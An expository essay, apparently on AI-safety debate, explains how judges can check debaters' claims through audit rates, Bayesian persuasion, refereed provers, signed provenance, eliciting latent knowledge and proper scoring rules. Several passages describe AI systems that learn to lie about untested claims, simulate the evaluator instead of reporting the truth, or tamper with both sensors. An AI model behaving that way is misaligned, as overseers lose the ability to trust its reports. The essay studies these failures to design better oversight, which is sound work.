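Suppose that the judge in the bridge dispute thinks the coating is as likely to be good as bad. Suppose also that 90 per cent of good coatings pass the six-week test, and 20 per cent of bad ones do. The chance that the coating is good is then

- after a pass, (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55, or 82 per cent;
- after a fail, (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.05 / 0.45, or 11 per cent.

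To decide whether to pay for this test, the city has to compare what it would do with and without the result. Suppose a good coating would gain the city 10 million dollars compared with its current paint, and a bad one would lose it 10 million. Without the test, the new coating is equally likely to be good or bad, so using it would gain nothing on average. With the test, the city uses the coating only after a pass. It then gains 10 million in 45 per cent of cases and loses 10 million in 10 per cent, for an average gain of 3.5 million. The test is therefore worth up to 3.5 million dollars to the city, less whatever it loses by waiting six weeks.

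The same test is worth less when the judge is already fairly sure. If the debate has left the judge 80 per cent sure that the coating is good, the city would use it anyway and expect to gain 6 million. The test raises this to 6.8 million, so it is worth only 0.8 million. It is worth nothing above about 89 per cent, where the coating would probably be good even after a fail, or below about 18 per cent, where it would probably be bad even after a pass. Good arguments can therefore save the cost of a test, and a test is most useful when the arguments have left the judge undecided.

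The debaters may also disagree about how reliable the test is. If Bob shows that 60 per cent of bad coatings pass, a pass raises the judge's confidence only from 50 to 60 per cent, and the test is worth 1.5 million instead of 3.5 million. Any claim about this pass rate is itself an external claim. The laboratory could estimate the rate by testing coatings known to have failed on other bridges, but this takes more tests.

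Repeating the test helps if the errors are independent. Two passes would then make the judge 95 per cent sure that the coating is good. But if bad coatings pass because the salt spray in the laboratory's chamber is too weak, a second panel will pass for the same reason.

### How often must the tests really run?

A trained debater learns from its average reward over many debates, so developers need to test only some of its claims, provided that it cannot predict which ones. Suppose that a debater gains 1 when its claim stands and loses P when a test goes against it, and that the developers test a fraction r of claims. If the debater knows that the coating is bad, a test exposes the lie 80 per cent of the time. On average, the lie earns

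1 − 0.8 × r × (1 + P).

The expected gain from lying reaches zero when r = 1 / (0.8 × (1 + P)). If a caught liar loses as much as a successful one gains (P = 1), the developers have to test 62.5 per cent of claims to reach that point. If a caught liar loses nine times the gain (P = 9), testing 12.5 per cent is enough.

Honest debaters are sometimes penalized too, because one good coating in ten fails. With even stakes, one honest claim in 16 ends in a penalty of 1. With the ninefold penalty, one in 80 ends in a penalty of 9. Honest debaters earn 0.875 on average either way, so the harsher penalty reduces the number of tests without lowering their average, though the few who are penalized lose nine times as much.

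These rates deter a debater who knows that its claim is false, but not one who is guessing. At either rate, a debater who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the coating is good still gains 0.26 on average by claiming that it is. With the ninefold penalty, developers have to test 22 per cent of claims to ensure that debaters gain on average only from claims that are more likely true than false. With even stakes, no testing rate is high enough, because even if developers tested every claim, debaters would gain on average from any claim with a better than 43 per cent chance of being true.

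A rival who knows the facts can reduce the number of tests further by saying which claims to test. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) study a judge with two competing provers. They argue that large enough rewards for exposing the other side's inconsistencies, together with harsh penalties, would keep both provers from saying anything the other could show to be inconsistent, even if neither is honest by nature.

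### Who chooses the test

A debater who chooses the test can mislead the judge without hiding or faking anything. Suppose half of such coatings are good, and a bad one would cost the city three times what a good one gains. The city will then use a coating only if it is at least 75 per cent likely to be good. Alice wants the sale and can design any test she likes, so she picks one that passes every good coating and a third of the bad ones. After a pass, the coating is good with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/3), which is exactly 75 per cent. The city therefore buys two times in three, whereas it would buy only half the time if the test made no mistakes.

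The city knows how lenient the test is and reasons correctly from the result. It still gains nothing on average, because after a pass, buying is only as good as refusing. Economists call such situations Bayesian persuasion.

Bob wants the city to refuse the coating, so he has a reason to demand another test whenever it passes Alice's. The city is then about to buy, so another test can't hurt him, and a perfect one would find a bad coating one time in four. Alice has a similar reason to ask for another test whenever the city is about to refuse but still thinks the coating might be good. If either of them can always order a better test for free, they both stop only when the city knows whether the coating is good.

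Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) analyse a general version of this in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*. Several parties with no private information at the start publicly choose tests, see the results privately, and then send the decision-maker verifiable messages. Any party may choose any test, including one whose result depends on another party's result. Under these conditions, more competition tends to reveal more information.

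Debate most resembles the case where the parties want opposite things. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020), such parties choose tests at the same time, and the tests' errors are independent of each other. The game is in equilibrium when no party could do better by changing only its own choice. When there are only two possibilities, such as a good or a bad coating, the tests fully reveal the truth in every equilibrium, unless a party does not care how the game goes. The paper's introduction cites other models in which competition reduces what the parties disclose, so the result depends on the details of the model.

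*Collective Sampling* (Zhou, 2023) models evidence that arrives over time, with each party paying a running cost until all of them agree to stop. In this model, adding parties or making their interests less alike brings out more information. This suggests that neither debater should be able to end the testing alone.

In the laboratory experiment reported in *Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021), two senders revealed more in total than one did, the first sender relied less on a noisy test, and the receiver earned more. But the senders did not reveal everything, although theory predicts that they would.

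The theory also does not make better tests available. A perfect test of the coating takes twenty years. If the corrosion chamber is the best test available, competition between Alice and Bob cannot raise confidence after a pass above 82 per cent.

### Letting the debaters do the measuring

Tests are often expensive for the judge, but in some disputes the judge can leave nearly all of them to the debaters. *Refereed Learning* gives the example of a researcher who wants to know which of two AI models more accurately predicts how proteins interact. Checking a single prediction often means making and purifying the proteins, then imaging them with an electron microscope at very low temperature.

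Suppose that the researcher wants to compare the two error rates to within about five percentage points. Leaving out constant factors, the number of experiments that the researcher has to run is as follows:

| Who helps the researcher | Experiments by the researcher | How the researcher checks the helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 400 | No check needed |
| One untrusted helper | 20 | The researcher already knows 20 of the answers, and the helper does not know which |
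| Two rivals, at least one of them honest | 1 | The rivals point to a disagreement, and the researcher runs that experiment |

The method for one helper comes from Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*. The researcher randomly mixes a few questions with known answers into those sent to the helper. If the helper falsifies 10 per cent of its answers, the chance that it answers all the known questions truthfully is about 12 per cent with 20 such questions and half a per cent with 50. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), which also deals with claims about how a model performs, describes this framework as perhaps the closest to its own in its goals.

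With two rivals, the researcher picks proteins at random and asks both rivals for each model's predictions and the experimental results. If their reports differ anywhere, the researcher checks one of the values they disagree on and from then on uses the values of the rival who was right.

The honest rival still has to know the experimental results, so it must have run the experiments or have a reliable way to predict them. Canetti and colleagues reduce the number of results needed with a variant that uses only proteins on which the two models disagree, since the others cannot show which model is better. This is the rule for choosing tests in a debate, applied to thousands of possible tests at once. If the researcher will accept a model whose error rate is up to one and a half times the better one's, plus five percentage points, each rival needs only about five experimental results, again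 leaving out constants.

The researcher must be able to choose which experiment to run. If they can only see results for proteins drawn at random, a dishonest rival can claim that the worse model is perfect, and the researcher cannot refute this until a draw includes a protein that the model gets wrong. Canetti and colleagues prove that in this case the judge needs at least 1/η results to compare error rates to within η, which means at least 20 results to compare them to within five percentage points. A judge who cannot choose the observations loses most of the advantage of having two debaters.

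The method also relies on the disputed experiment giving the right answer, because that one experiment decides whose whole set of results the researcher uses. If it is wrong one time in ten, the researcher throws out the honest rival's results one time in ten. Running it three times and going with the majority lowers this to just under 3 per cent, if the errors are independent.

Protocols with two rival provers are already used in practice to check computations, though not experiments. According to Canetti and colleagues, a commercial application uses one to give competing operators a reason to be truthful. These protocols check fully specified calculations on data the judge can read, and rerunning a disputed step always gives the same result.

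### Checking a study without repeating it

Some leaf claims are about a whole body of data, such as how often steel rusts under different conditions. A judge could check such a claim by repeating the study. Goldwasser and colleagues ask when the judge can check it with much less data than the study needed, by interacting with a party the judge does not trust.

Suppose that Alice offers a rule that steel rusts wherever the humidity is above 45 per cent, and that it is wrong 15 per cent of the time. The judge can measure the 15 per cent with a modest random sample. It is much harder to tell whether 15 per cent is good, because some other threshold might be wrong only 2 per cent of the time. Alice can prove that there is no such threshold by making two claims:

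- 15 per cent of all samples rusted at a humidity below 50.
- 15 per cent of all samples stayed clean at a humidity above 60.

A threshold below 50 is wrong about every sample in the second group, and any other threshold is wrong about every sample in the first, so every threshold rule has an error rate of at least 15 per cent. The judge needs about 550 random samples to check the size of both groups to within about three percentage points, however large Alice's study was.

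The saving grows as the rules get more complicated. If each of d kinds of steel has its own threshold, finding a good set of thresholds takes a number of samples proportional to d, but checking a proposed set takes a number roughly proportional to the square root of d. For 10,000 kinds of steel, leaving out constants and smaller factors, finding a set takes about 10,000 samples and checking one takes about 100. The guarantee is somewhat looser, since the judge may accept a rule with up to twice the lowest possible error rate, plus a small margin.

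Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a family of rules for which the judge needs about as much data to check an answer as to find one, whatever the other party knows. They suggest their method as a cheaper alternative to full replication for four specific types of scientific study, and do not claim it would solve science's wider replication problems.

Other work covers claims about the data themselves. *Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) considers claims that do not depend on what the categories are called, such as how many different kinds of defect a factory produces. With a million possible kinds, estimating this number without help takes on the order of 72,000 samples. If an untrusted party makes a claim and answers one message, checking the claim takes about a thousand, again leaving out constants and smaller factors. *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property*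 (Herman and Rothblum, 2025) extends this to a very wide range of claims with four messages, and proves that no method can use many fewer samples.

A thousand samples is still a lot if each one is a corrosion test. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, show that the number can drop to a small constant if the claim is that two things differ, rather than that they are the same. Suppose Bob says that the manufacturer has changed the coating since the old trial, and the archive has kept some of the old paint. The judge tosses a coin to choose the old coating or the new one, hands Bob an unlabelled panel painted with it, and asks him which it is. If the coatings are identical, Bob can only guess, and his chance of getting twelve panels in a row right is 1 in 4,096. If they clearly differ and he has a way to detect it, he gets them all right. The judge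 needs only a dozen panels, even if the formula could have changed in millions of ways.

Alice has no matching way to prove that nothing has changed. Canonne and colleagues make this precise for the claim that data are spread evenly over k possibilities. An honest party's answers follow from that claim, so the judge could work them out alone, and the conversation saves no samples. The judge still needs about the square root of k samples, even with several parties who all know the data and support the claim.

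A debate may avoid this limit because it has an opposing debater. If Bob can detect any difference and gains by showing one, his failure in the blind test is evidence that the coatings are the same. As with the unspent pixel, that evidence is only as strong as Bob's ability to find a real difference.

### Tests that do not settle the dispute

A debater can propose a test that sounds relevant but can't distinguish a true claim from a false one. If the bridge stands by the sea, for example, good and bad coatings alike will pass a trial in fresh water. Bob can expose this by giving his own estimate of how often bad coatings pass. He has a harder time if Alice runs a good test many times and shows only the best result. A bad coating passes the six-week test one time in five, so if Alice tests ten panels, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one passes. Whoever runs the tests therefore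 has to report all of them, including any that a debater ordered and then dropped.

The debaters may also agree on the result but disagree about what it means. If the panel has rusted only around a scratch, Alice can say that scratches do not count, and Bob can say that every bridge gets scratched. Barnes and colleagues ran into the same problem in their physics debates. Claims had to fit into 250 characters, and a dishonest debater could later say it had meant whatever suited the argument at that moment. Several of their questions were also underspecified, which they noticed only when they tried to build a case for the wrong answer.

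They dealt with ambiguity through cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent as it was just after making the claim. This suits experiments well because a copy of Alice from before the test does not know where the rust will appear. Bob can ask it whether rust around a scratch counts as a failure, and it cannot choose its answer to suit the result. The method works only for complications that somebody thinks to ask about, before or after the test, and only for debaters that developers can copy.

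Cost limits testing more in training than in a single decision. The city may be willing to pay for one corrosion test, but if developers train debaters on 10,000 such disputes, testing 12.5 per cent of them takes 1,250 tests. Developers could save money by testing only the claims that are cheap to test, but a debater could learn that it is safe to lie about the expensive ones.

Some experiments are too dangerous to run, such as adding weight to an old bridge until it falls to find out how much it can carry, or infecting people with a modified virus to find out whether it spreads between them. For systems that act in the world, Irving and colleagues propose one debate for each action. Running an experiment is an action, so the debaters could first argue about whether it is safe enough to run.

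If an experiment is too dangerous to run, a debater can propose a substitute, such as a scale model of a bridge. The debaters then have to settle whether the model fails in the same way as the real bridge, which is another factual claim and often one that nobody can test without the dangerous experiment. Other claims, such as a coating's condition after twenty years, can be checked by waiting. If a claim has neither a safe test nor a later outcome to check it against, a debater who knows this can lie about it without the risk that an audit will expose the lie.

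## Why should the judge believe the measurement?

Even when the judge has a test result, a debater can still dispute how it was produced. A measurement is trusted if the judge accepts its origin and accuracy without relying on either debater, and few measurements meet that standard at first.

In the bridge dispute, suppose the manufacturer has painted a trial stretch of one girder, and the coating must be at least 250 micrometres thick to keep water out. An inspector measures its thickness. Alice says it is 310 micrometres, and Bob says it is 130.

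### From the girder to the judge

The figure reaches the judge in five steps, and each can spoil it.

| Step | How the thickness figure can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Instrument | The gauge measures the distance from its tip to the steel, so old paint under the new coating counts as new |
| Operator | The inspector measures only the parts within easy reach, where the painter also did the best work |
| Record | The gauge shows 130 and the inspector types 310 |
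| Transmission | The office sends the file for another girder |
| Summary | The report gives the average and leaves out the thinnest spot |

Alice and Bob could disagree only because they summarized the same readings differently. If nine readings are 330 and one is 130, Alice's 310 is the average and Bob's 130 is the lowest reading, so both are right. If rust starts where the coating is thinnest, Bob's figure matters more, but a judge who has only the average can't know that a thin spot exists.

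Having the raw record does not help a judge who cannot read it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that sends a person all the data from its camera and its LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The person cannot interpret the LiDAR's clouds of points, and so has to rely on the drone's summary to learn an object's shape from them.

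Small risks at each step add up. If each of the five steps goes right 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five go right only 90 per cent of the time. Making one step perfect raises this to 92 per cent.

### What a signature proves

A judge who relies on the figure is assuming three things:

1. Nobody has altered the record.
2. The record came from the stated instrument.
3. The instrument tracked the quantity in dispute, here the thickness of the new coating.

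Cryptography helps most with the first. A digital signature is a code that someone computes from a file and a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, and the check fails if any digit of the file has changed since signing.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, publishes a standard that uses signatures to record the history of images, videos, recordings and documents. C2PA (2025) calls the signed record a Content Credential. The record contains "assertions", which C2PA defines in its guidance for implementers as statements by an actor about when, where and how a file arose or changed. One assertion must say how the file began, for example that somebody took a photograph or opened an existing file for editing.

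Whoever signs the file vouches that the reading came from gauge 17. If the inspector's office signs, the judge relies on the office. If the gauge has its own key and signs each reading immediately, the judge can detect a typing error or a change in transit, but relies on whoever built the gauge and protects its key. The gauge's signature still does not show whether the inspector held it against new paint or old.

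C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, says that validation should establish only that the assertions belong to the file, are correctly formed and have not been tampered with. The 2025 white paper adds that credentials do not show whether the provenance data is "true". The history may also have gaps, because someone can edit a file without updating its credential. A later signer can issue a new one, and trust in the file then depends on that signer. So the standard can establish the first property from the moment of signing, and the second as far as the judge trusts the signer, but not the third.

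To establish the third property, the judge needs evidence about the instrument. Bob could ask the inspector to measure a metal plate with a coating known to be 250 micrometres thick. If the gauge shows 430, the judge has a reason to doubt the figure of 310. But somebody measured that coating with another instrument, so the judge eventually has to accept some reading without checking it further.

### When the sensor shows what the overseer hopes to see

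Friedl and colleagues give an example in which the first two properties hold and the third fails. An AI system answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. The station's wind gauge jams and from then on always shows "no wind". The reports are genuine and come from the stated instrument, but they are wrong.

The answers the system learns to give depend on how its developers check them. If they compare its answers with readings from a different station, a capable system that discovers the gauge is jammed will stop repeating "no wind" and estimate the wind from the other measurements. If they compare its answers with the jammed gauge, "no wind" scores best, even when the system has worked out that a gale is blowing.

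A debate can go wrong in the same way. If the judge settles a dispute about the wind by reading the jammed gauge, the debater who truthfully says it has jammed loses. Over many debates, this trains debaters to predict the gauge's reading instead of the wind. The honest debater needs a way to challenge the gauge itself as well as its reading, and the judge needs some other observation to decide that challenge.

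*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) often called ELK, treats this as a central problem in AI alignment. It describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that chooses actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of those actions might interfere with the sensors, producing good pictures but a terrible outcome. The model may contain the information that a camera is misleading, but nobody watching the camera would know. The problem is how to train the model to report such "latent", or hidden, knowledge.

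A later ARC post uses the example of a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. Suppose that developers train a model to say whether the diamond is still there, using cases where people know the answer. Two ways of answering would do equally well. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes both:

- A "direct translator" faithfully reports what the model internally represents.
- A "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the limited evidence available to them.

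The human simulator and the direct translator give different answers only when the evidence would mislead a person, and people cannot label those cases correctly for training. If such a case gets into the training data with the wrong label, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator.

Friedl and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it is what the system itself thinks most likely. In symbols, y is an honest answer about an unknown quantity Y if, for every other possible value y′,

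P(Y = y given what the system observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ given what the system observes),

where P stands for the system's own probabilities. An evaluator gives a reward of 1 when the answer matches the evaluator's own best guess, and 0 otherwise. The paper's main results concern "robustly capable" systems, which keep choosing the best-scoring answers when conditions change:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system ends up simulating the evaluator.
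- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions, training may still produce a simulator, as long as the method has no preference among robustly capable systems.

The second result is more surprising because it applies even to perfect feedback. It shows that feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee honesty, but not how likely a simulator is. Friedl and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, that a capable enough system with enough information is truthful whenever it is honest, so rewarding true answers does reward honest ones. The problem arises when the system meets questions unlike those in training.

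Their proofs assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. ARC thinks the core difficulty is that the variables may differ, so someone has to learn how to map the AI's model of the world onto a human one.

### Research on the problem since 2021

The original report tested ideas through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for a case where it would fail. Christiano and colleagues considered a series of richer training datasets and argued that none solved the problem.

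ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the normal reason for a prediction inside the model, using cases without tampering, and then checking whether the same reason explains each new prediction. Normally, the diamond appears on camera because light reflects off an object that stays where it is. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, the picture stays the same but the reason for it changes. This approach would bear directly on the third property, because it checks why the reading looks as it does. For small artificial worlds, ARC expected that simply training a model to tell tampered cases from normal ones should work, because there is little reason to think a human simulator would be easier to learn there.

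The idea has not become a working method. Some at ARC remain optimistic, but one of its researchers wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that nobody had managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it had mostly been set aside. ARC was concentrating on estimating a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings instead of from samples of its output. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by its returning executive director, estimates about a 10 per cent chance that the organisation will reach its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete, and names finding explanations at all as the probable bottleneck.

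Two other papers from 2026 describe different ways to train models to report honestly. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model during training how good its evaluator is, from weak to strong, and then asking it in use to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. It cites evidence that models often hold relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. For example, signals inside a model can help predict whether a statement is true even when the text is misleading. But no training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so the method relies on the model generalizing correctly from imperfect ones.

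*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) answers the objection that the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) defeats any safety argument based on AI honesty. Its system writes facts and people's statements in different forms, so a user can ask whether the wind is blowing instead of what a person would report. The same language covers observed and unobserved things, and training penalises explanations whose stated probabilities are inconsistent. The paper limits this reply to knowledge that the model can put into words. Consistency alone also would not expose a wind gauge stuck at zero, since a calm day would explain its readings without contradiction.

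### What a second instrument adds

A judge who cannot rely on a debater to report a faulty instrument can use a second instrument, but this helps less if the two go wrong for the same reasons. Suppose two gauges each test whether the coating is thick enough, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Both will be wrong 1 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but nearly 10 per cent of the time if the errors have the same cause, such as a faulty calibration plate used for both.

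Most real cases fall in between, because two readings often share some of the steps on the way to the judge. Suppose again that each of the five steps fails 2 per cent of the time. Two inspectors use different gauges, but the same office types up, sends and summarises their results, so a mistake there affects both. The chance that both figures are wrong is then about 6 per cent. A third gauge and inspector would lower it only to 5.9 per cent, because nearly all the risk comes from the office. Sending the second result through a separate office would reduce it to about 0.9 per cent.

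The discovery of Neptune, which Friedl and colleagues use to explain hidden variables, also shows how persuasive independent evidence can be. Astronomers calculated the planet's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope at that part of the sky and found the planet within about one degree of the calculated position. The sighting was persuasive because a mistake in the calculation would not have made a planet appear there.

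Frequent agreement does not prove that two instruments are independent. Two gauges that each err independently on 10 per cent of readings should disagree on 18 per cent, so the chance of no disagreement in 30 readings is about 1 in 400. If they never disagree, either both are more accurate than the judge thought or they share errors. To find out which, somebody has to test them on coatings of known thickness.

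The random-oracle theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues assumes such independence. If all 20 million readings came from one miscalibrated gauge, the judge would get a very precise but wrong estimate of the thickness.

An AI system with access to both instruments could cause both to give false readings, however different the instruments are. The second reading should therefore come from something that neither debater can influence. One response to ARC's report proposed using a held-back sensor to detect failures. Such a sensor helps only as long as it stays out of training, because if developers reward a system for matching the sensor, the system will learn to predict that sensor too.

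### Who declares what happened

Sometimes the judge can check the facts, but people dispute who has the authority to state them. This happened in March 2025 on Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. Polymarket settles bets through UMA, a system that its users call an "optimistic oracle". CoinDesk (2025) explains that anyone can propose a result by putting up a bond of 750 dollars in a digital currency, and anyone can challenge it. If there is a dispute, holders of UMA's tokens vote.

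About 7 million dollars was at stake in a Polymarket bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April. Between 24 and 25 March the market's probability of "yes" jumped from 9 to 100 per cent, although the two sides had not reached an official agreement, and the bet then resolved as "yes". Jakobson, in *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Mineral Deal Debacle Traced to Oracle Whale*, called the resolution premature and blamed a flaw in the oracle system.

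CoinDesk reported that many users suspected a large holder of UMA tokens of manipulation. Web3 Is Going Just Great, in *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, states as fact that one large holder cast enough "yes" votes to sway the result. Polymarket acknowledged that the market had "resolved against the expectations of our users" but refused to give refunds.

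UMA's procedure resembles a debate because a claim stands unless someone challenges it, and challenges go to a judge. In this case, a challenge reached the judges, who were UMA's voters. They could learn from press reports that there was no official agreement. But their votes were weighted by the tokens they held, not by how well they knew the facts. The bond was about one nine-thousandth of the money at stake, so it did little to discourage a false proposal. Any voter who had also bet on the question had a reason to vote for the outcome they had bet on.

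If developers had rewarded an AI forecaster according to the official result, they would have penalised it for saying there would be no deal by 25 March. To score well, it would have had to predict the token holders' vote.

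## Can a claim be rewarded or punished once the facts come in?

A judge who cannot check a claim today can sometimes check it later. If Alice says in February that the river will not flood the town this spring, everybody in the town will know by June whether it did. Delayed verification turns this into a training signal:

1. A debater states the claim, the probability that it is true, and the date and source that will settle it.
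2. The developers store the statement where no debater can change it.
3. On that date, somebody looks up the outcome and scores the probability.
4. The developers use the score to adjust the model, so that it becomes more likely to give probabilities of the kind that score well.

The third step needs an outcome that people agree on, which the bet on Ukraine's mineral deal lacked.

Scoring also works for one-off events, which are a problem for the theorem about random oracles. Under the judge's test in that theorem, an honest 30 per cent forecast of a flood fails whether or not the flood happens. Scores add up across different claims, so an honest forecaster can do well over a year even if no event repeats.

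### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Let p be the probability that a debater states, and let y be 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. Two scores are in common use:

- The Brier score is (p − y)², and lower is better.
- The logarithmic score is ln p if the claim is true and ln(1 − p) if it is false, and higher is better.

Suppose the debater really thinks that the claim is true with probability q. Its expected Brier score is

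q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a debater who believes a claim has probability p and reports q expects a score of p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The debater cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q. A debater who thinks a flood is 30 per cent likely expects a score of 0.21 if it reports 30 per cent, 0.25 if it reports 50 per cent, and 0.30 if it reports zero.

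The expected logarithmic score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above q, so this score also peaks at p = q.

A scoring rule is proper if a debater gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes, and strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score. The Brier and logarithmic rules differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. A debater that gives 99.9 per cent to a false claim gets a Brier score of 0.998, where 1 is the worst possible. Its logarithmic score is −6.9, ten times as bad as the −0.69 it would get for saying 50 per cent, and that score worsens without limit as its confidence approaches 100 per cent.

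Developers often train reasoning models with a simpler reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes as a standard choice. A model that is 60 per cent sure of "yes" earns 0.6 on average if it always answers yes, but only 0.52 if it answers yes 60 per cent of the time. Training therefore pushes it towards always saying yes. For this reason, *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that models trained this way will be overconfident.

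The usual debate reward has the same defect. Suppose Alice and Bob both know that a claim is 60 per cent likely, and the debater whose probability turns out closer wins. If Bob says 60, Alice should say 61, because she wins whenever the claim is true. Bob should answer with 62, and both end up claiming certainty. Developers can avoid this by rewarding each debater with their own score minus their opponent's. This is still zero-sum, and Alice does best by being honest as long as Bob has to commit to his number without hearing hers.

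### How many claims does it take?

Luck has a large effect on any single score. Suppose that for some type of claim the right probability is 60 per cent. Alice always says 60 and Bob always says 50. When a claim comes true, Alice's logarithmic score beats Bob's by ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.182. When it doesn't, hers is worse by ln(0.5/0.4), or 0.223. Her average lead per claim is

0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 ≈ 0.02 nats,

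where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. If the judge starts with no preference between the two, the sum of these differences is the logarithm of the odds that Alice's probabilities are the right ones. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3 nats, so the judge needs about 150 resolved claims.

Alice needs about 150 claims on average to reach odds of 20 to 1. With 150 claims, she gets there only if at least 90 come true, which happens about half the time. About one time in nine, 82 or fewer come true and Bob is ahead, although he knows nothing. For a 90 per cent chance that Alice reaches 20 to 1, the judge needs about 400 claims.

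The number of claims needed depends heavily on how much Alice knows. If the right probability were 90 per cent and she said so, eight or nine claims would be enough, but if it were 51 per cent, she would need about 15,000.

The claims must also be independent. The town has only one spring a year, so Alice could forecast floods in 150 towns at once. But a wet spring floods many towns together, and if every ten towns share one river, the judge has closer to 15 independent claims than 150.

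### A lone forecaster can pass the test without knowing anything

Now suppose there is only one forecaster, and the judge wants to learn from its record whether it knows anything. Calibration alone can't show this. When a calibrated forecaster gives rain a 30 per cent chance, it rains about 30 per cent of the time. But in a city where it rains on 30 per cent of days, anyone can be calibrated by forecasting a 30 per cent chance every day.

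Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can pass the calibration test without even knowing how often it rains. Their algorithm picks its forecasts partly at random and passes whatever the weather does. Alvaro Sandroni extended the problem to a very broad class of tests in 2003. Pomatto's *Testable forecasts* (2021) summarises these results as showing that an uninformed forecaster can pass any test that gives a result in finite time and is unlikely to fail an expert who knows the true process, whatever that process is.

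To see why, suppose there is a game in which nature chooses the true probabilities and the forecaster then chooses what to report. A forecaster who could see nature's choice would report it and almost always pass, because experts rarely fail the test. A theorem about zero-sum games implies that, under suitable conditions, a player who may randomise does just as well without seeing the other's choice. So the forecaster can pass almost every time, whatever the true probabilities are, by choosing reports at random in the right proportions.

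In an example from Pomatto, a tester compares the forecaster with a benchmark, and the forecaster passes if it gave the actual sequence of events a higher probability than the benchmark did. With ten yes-or-no events, there are 1,024 possible sequences, and the benchmark gives each a probability of 1/1,024. The forecaster picks one sequence at random, gives it a probability of zero, and gives each of the others 1/1,023. It fails only if the sequence it picked happens, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

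This forecaster beats the benchmark only slightly, so a tester could reject it by requiring a wide margin. But if the ten events are fair coin tosses, the benchmark is exactly right, and even a real expert can't beat it. So the tester has to either reject some real experts or accept some frauds.

One solution is to assume something about the process. Pomatto proves which assumptions are strong enough, and shows that the best test then compares the forecaster with an imaginary observer who starts from a vague prior over the processes the assumption allows. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) similarly uses the tester's own prior beliefs. Its test wrongly rejects experts when the tester would soon have learned to predict the process anyway, but an expert matters less in those cases.

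A third test, from *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010), fits long-running claims better. The expert must name a date by which it will have learned enough to predict future frequencies sharply. Alice might say that after five years of inspections she will predict, to within two percentage points, what share of coated bridges will rust in later years. An uninformed forecaster cannot fake this if the process can be learned from data, but without that restriction the test is impossible.

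Paying an expert under a contract can also achieve things that a pass/fail test can't. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* (Olszewski and Peski, 2009) shows that there are often contracts under which a decision-maker does as well as if the expert had no reason to mislead, and no worse than without an expert if the expert knows nothing.

### What a rival forecaster adds

With two forecasters, the judge can compare them instead of testing one against an unknown truth. *Comparative testing of experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein) shows that a simple test can always identify which of two experts is informed. The judge needs no prior knowledge of the process that generates the outcomes and can reach any desired precision in a fixed time. According to *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008), the test multiplies the probabilities each expert gave to what actually happened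 and compares the two products, as in the 150-claim calculation.

It is easy to see why the trick with the random sequence fails here. Let A be the probability that the informed expert gave to the whole sequence of events that occurred, and B the probability that the other gave it. Since the informed expert's probabilities are the true ones, the average value of B/A is

Σ A × (B/A) = Σ B ≤ 1,

where the sums run over all possible sequences. A positive quantity that averages at most 1 can reach 20 at most one time in twenty. So the uninformed forecaster has at most a 5 per cent chance of finishing 20 times ahead, however it chooses its forecasts.

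Feinberg and Stewart use a different test, called cross-calibration, in which the judge checks each expert's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. Suppose one expert puts the chance of rising unemployment at 40 per cent in certain months and another puts it at 30 per cent in those same months. The actual frequency can match at most one of them. A real expert always passes in the long run, whatever the others do, while a false one fails for all but a small set of true processes, "small" in the topological sense.

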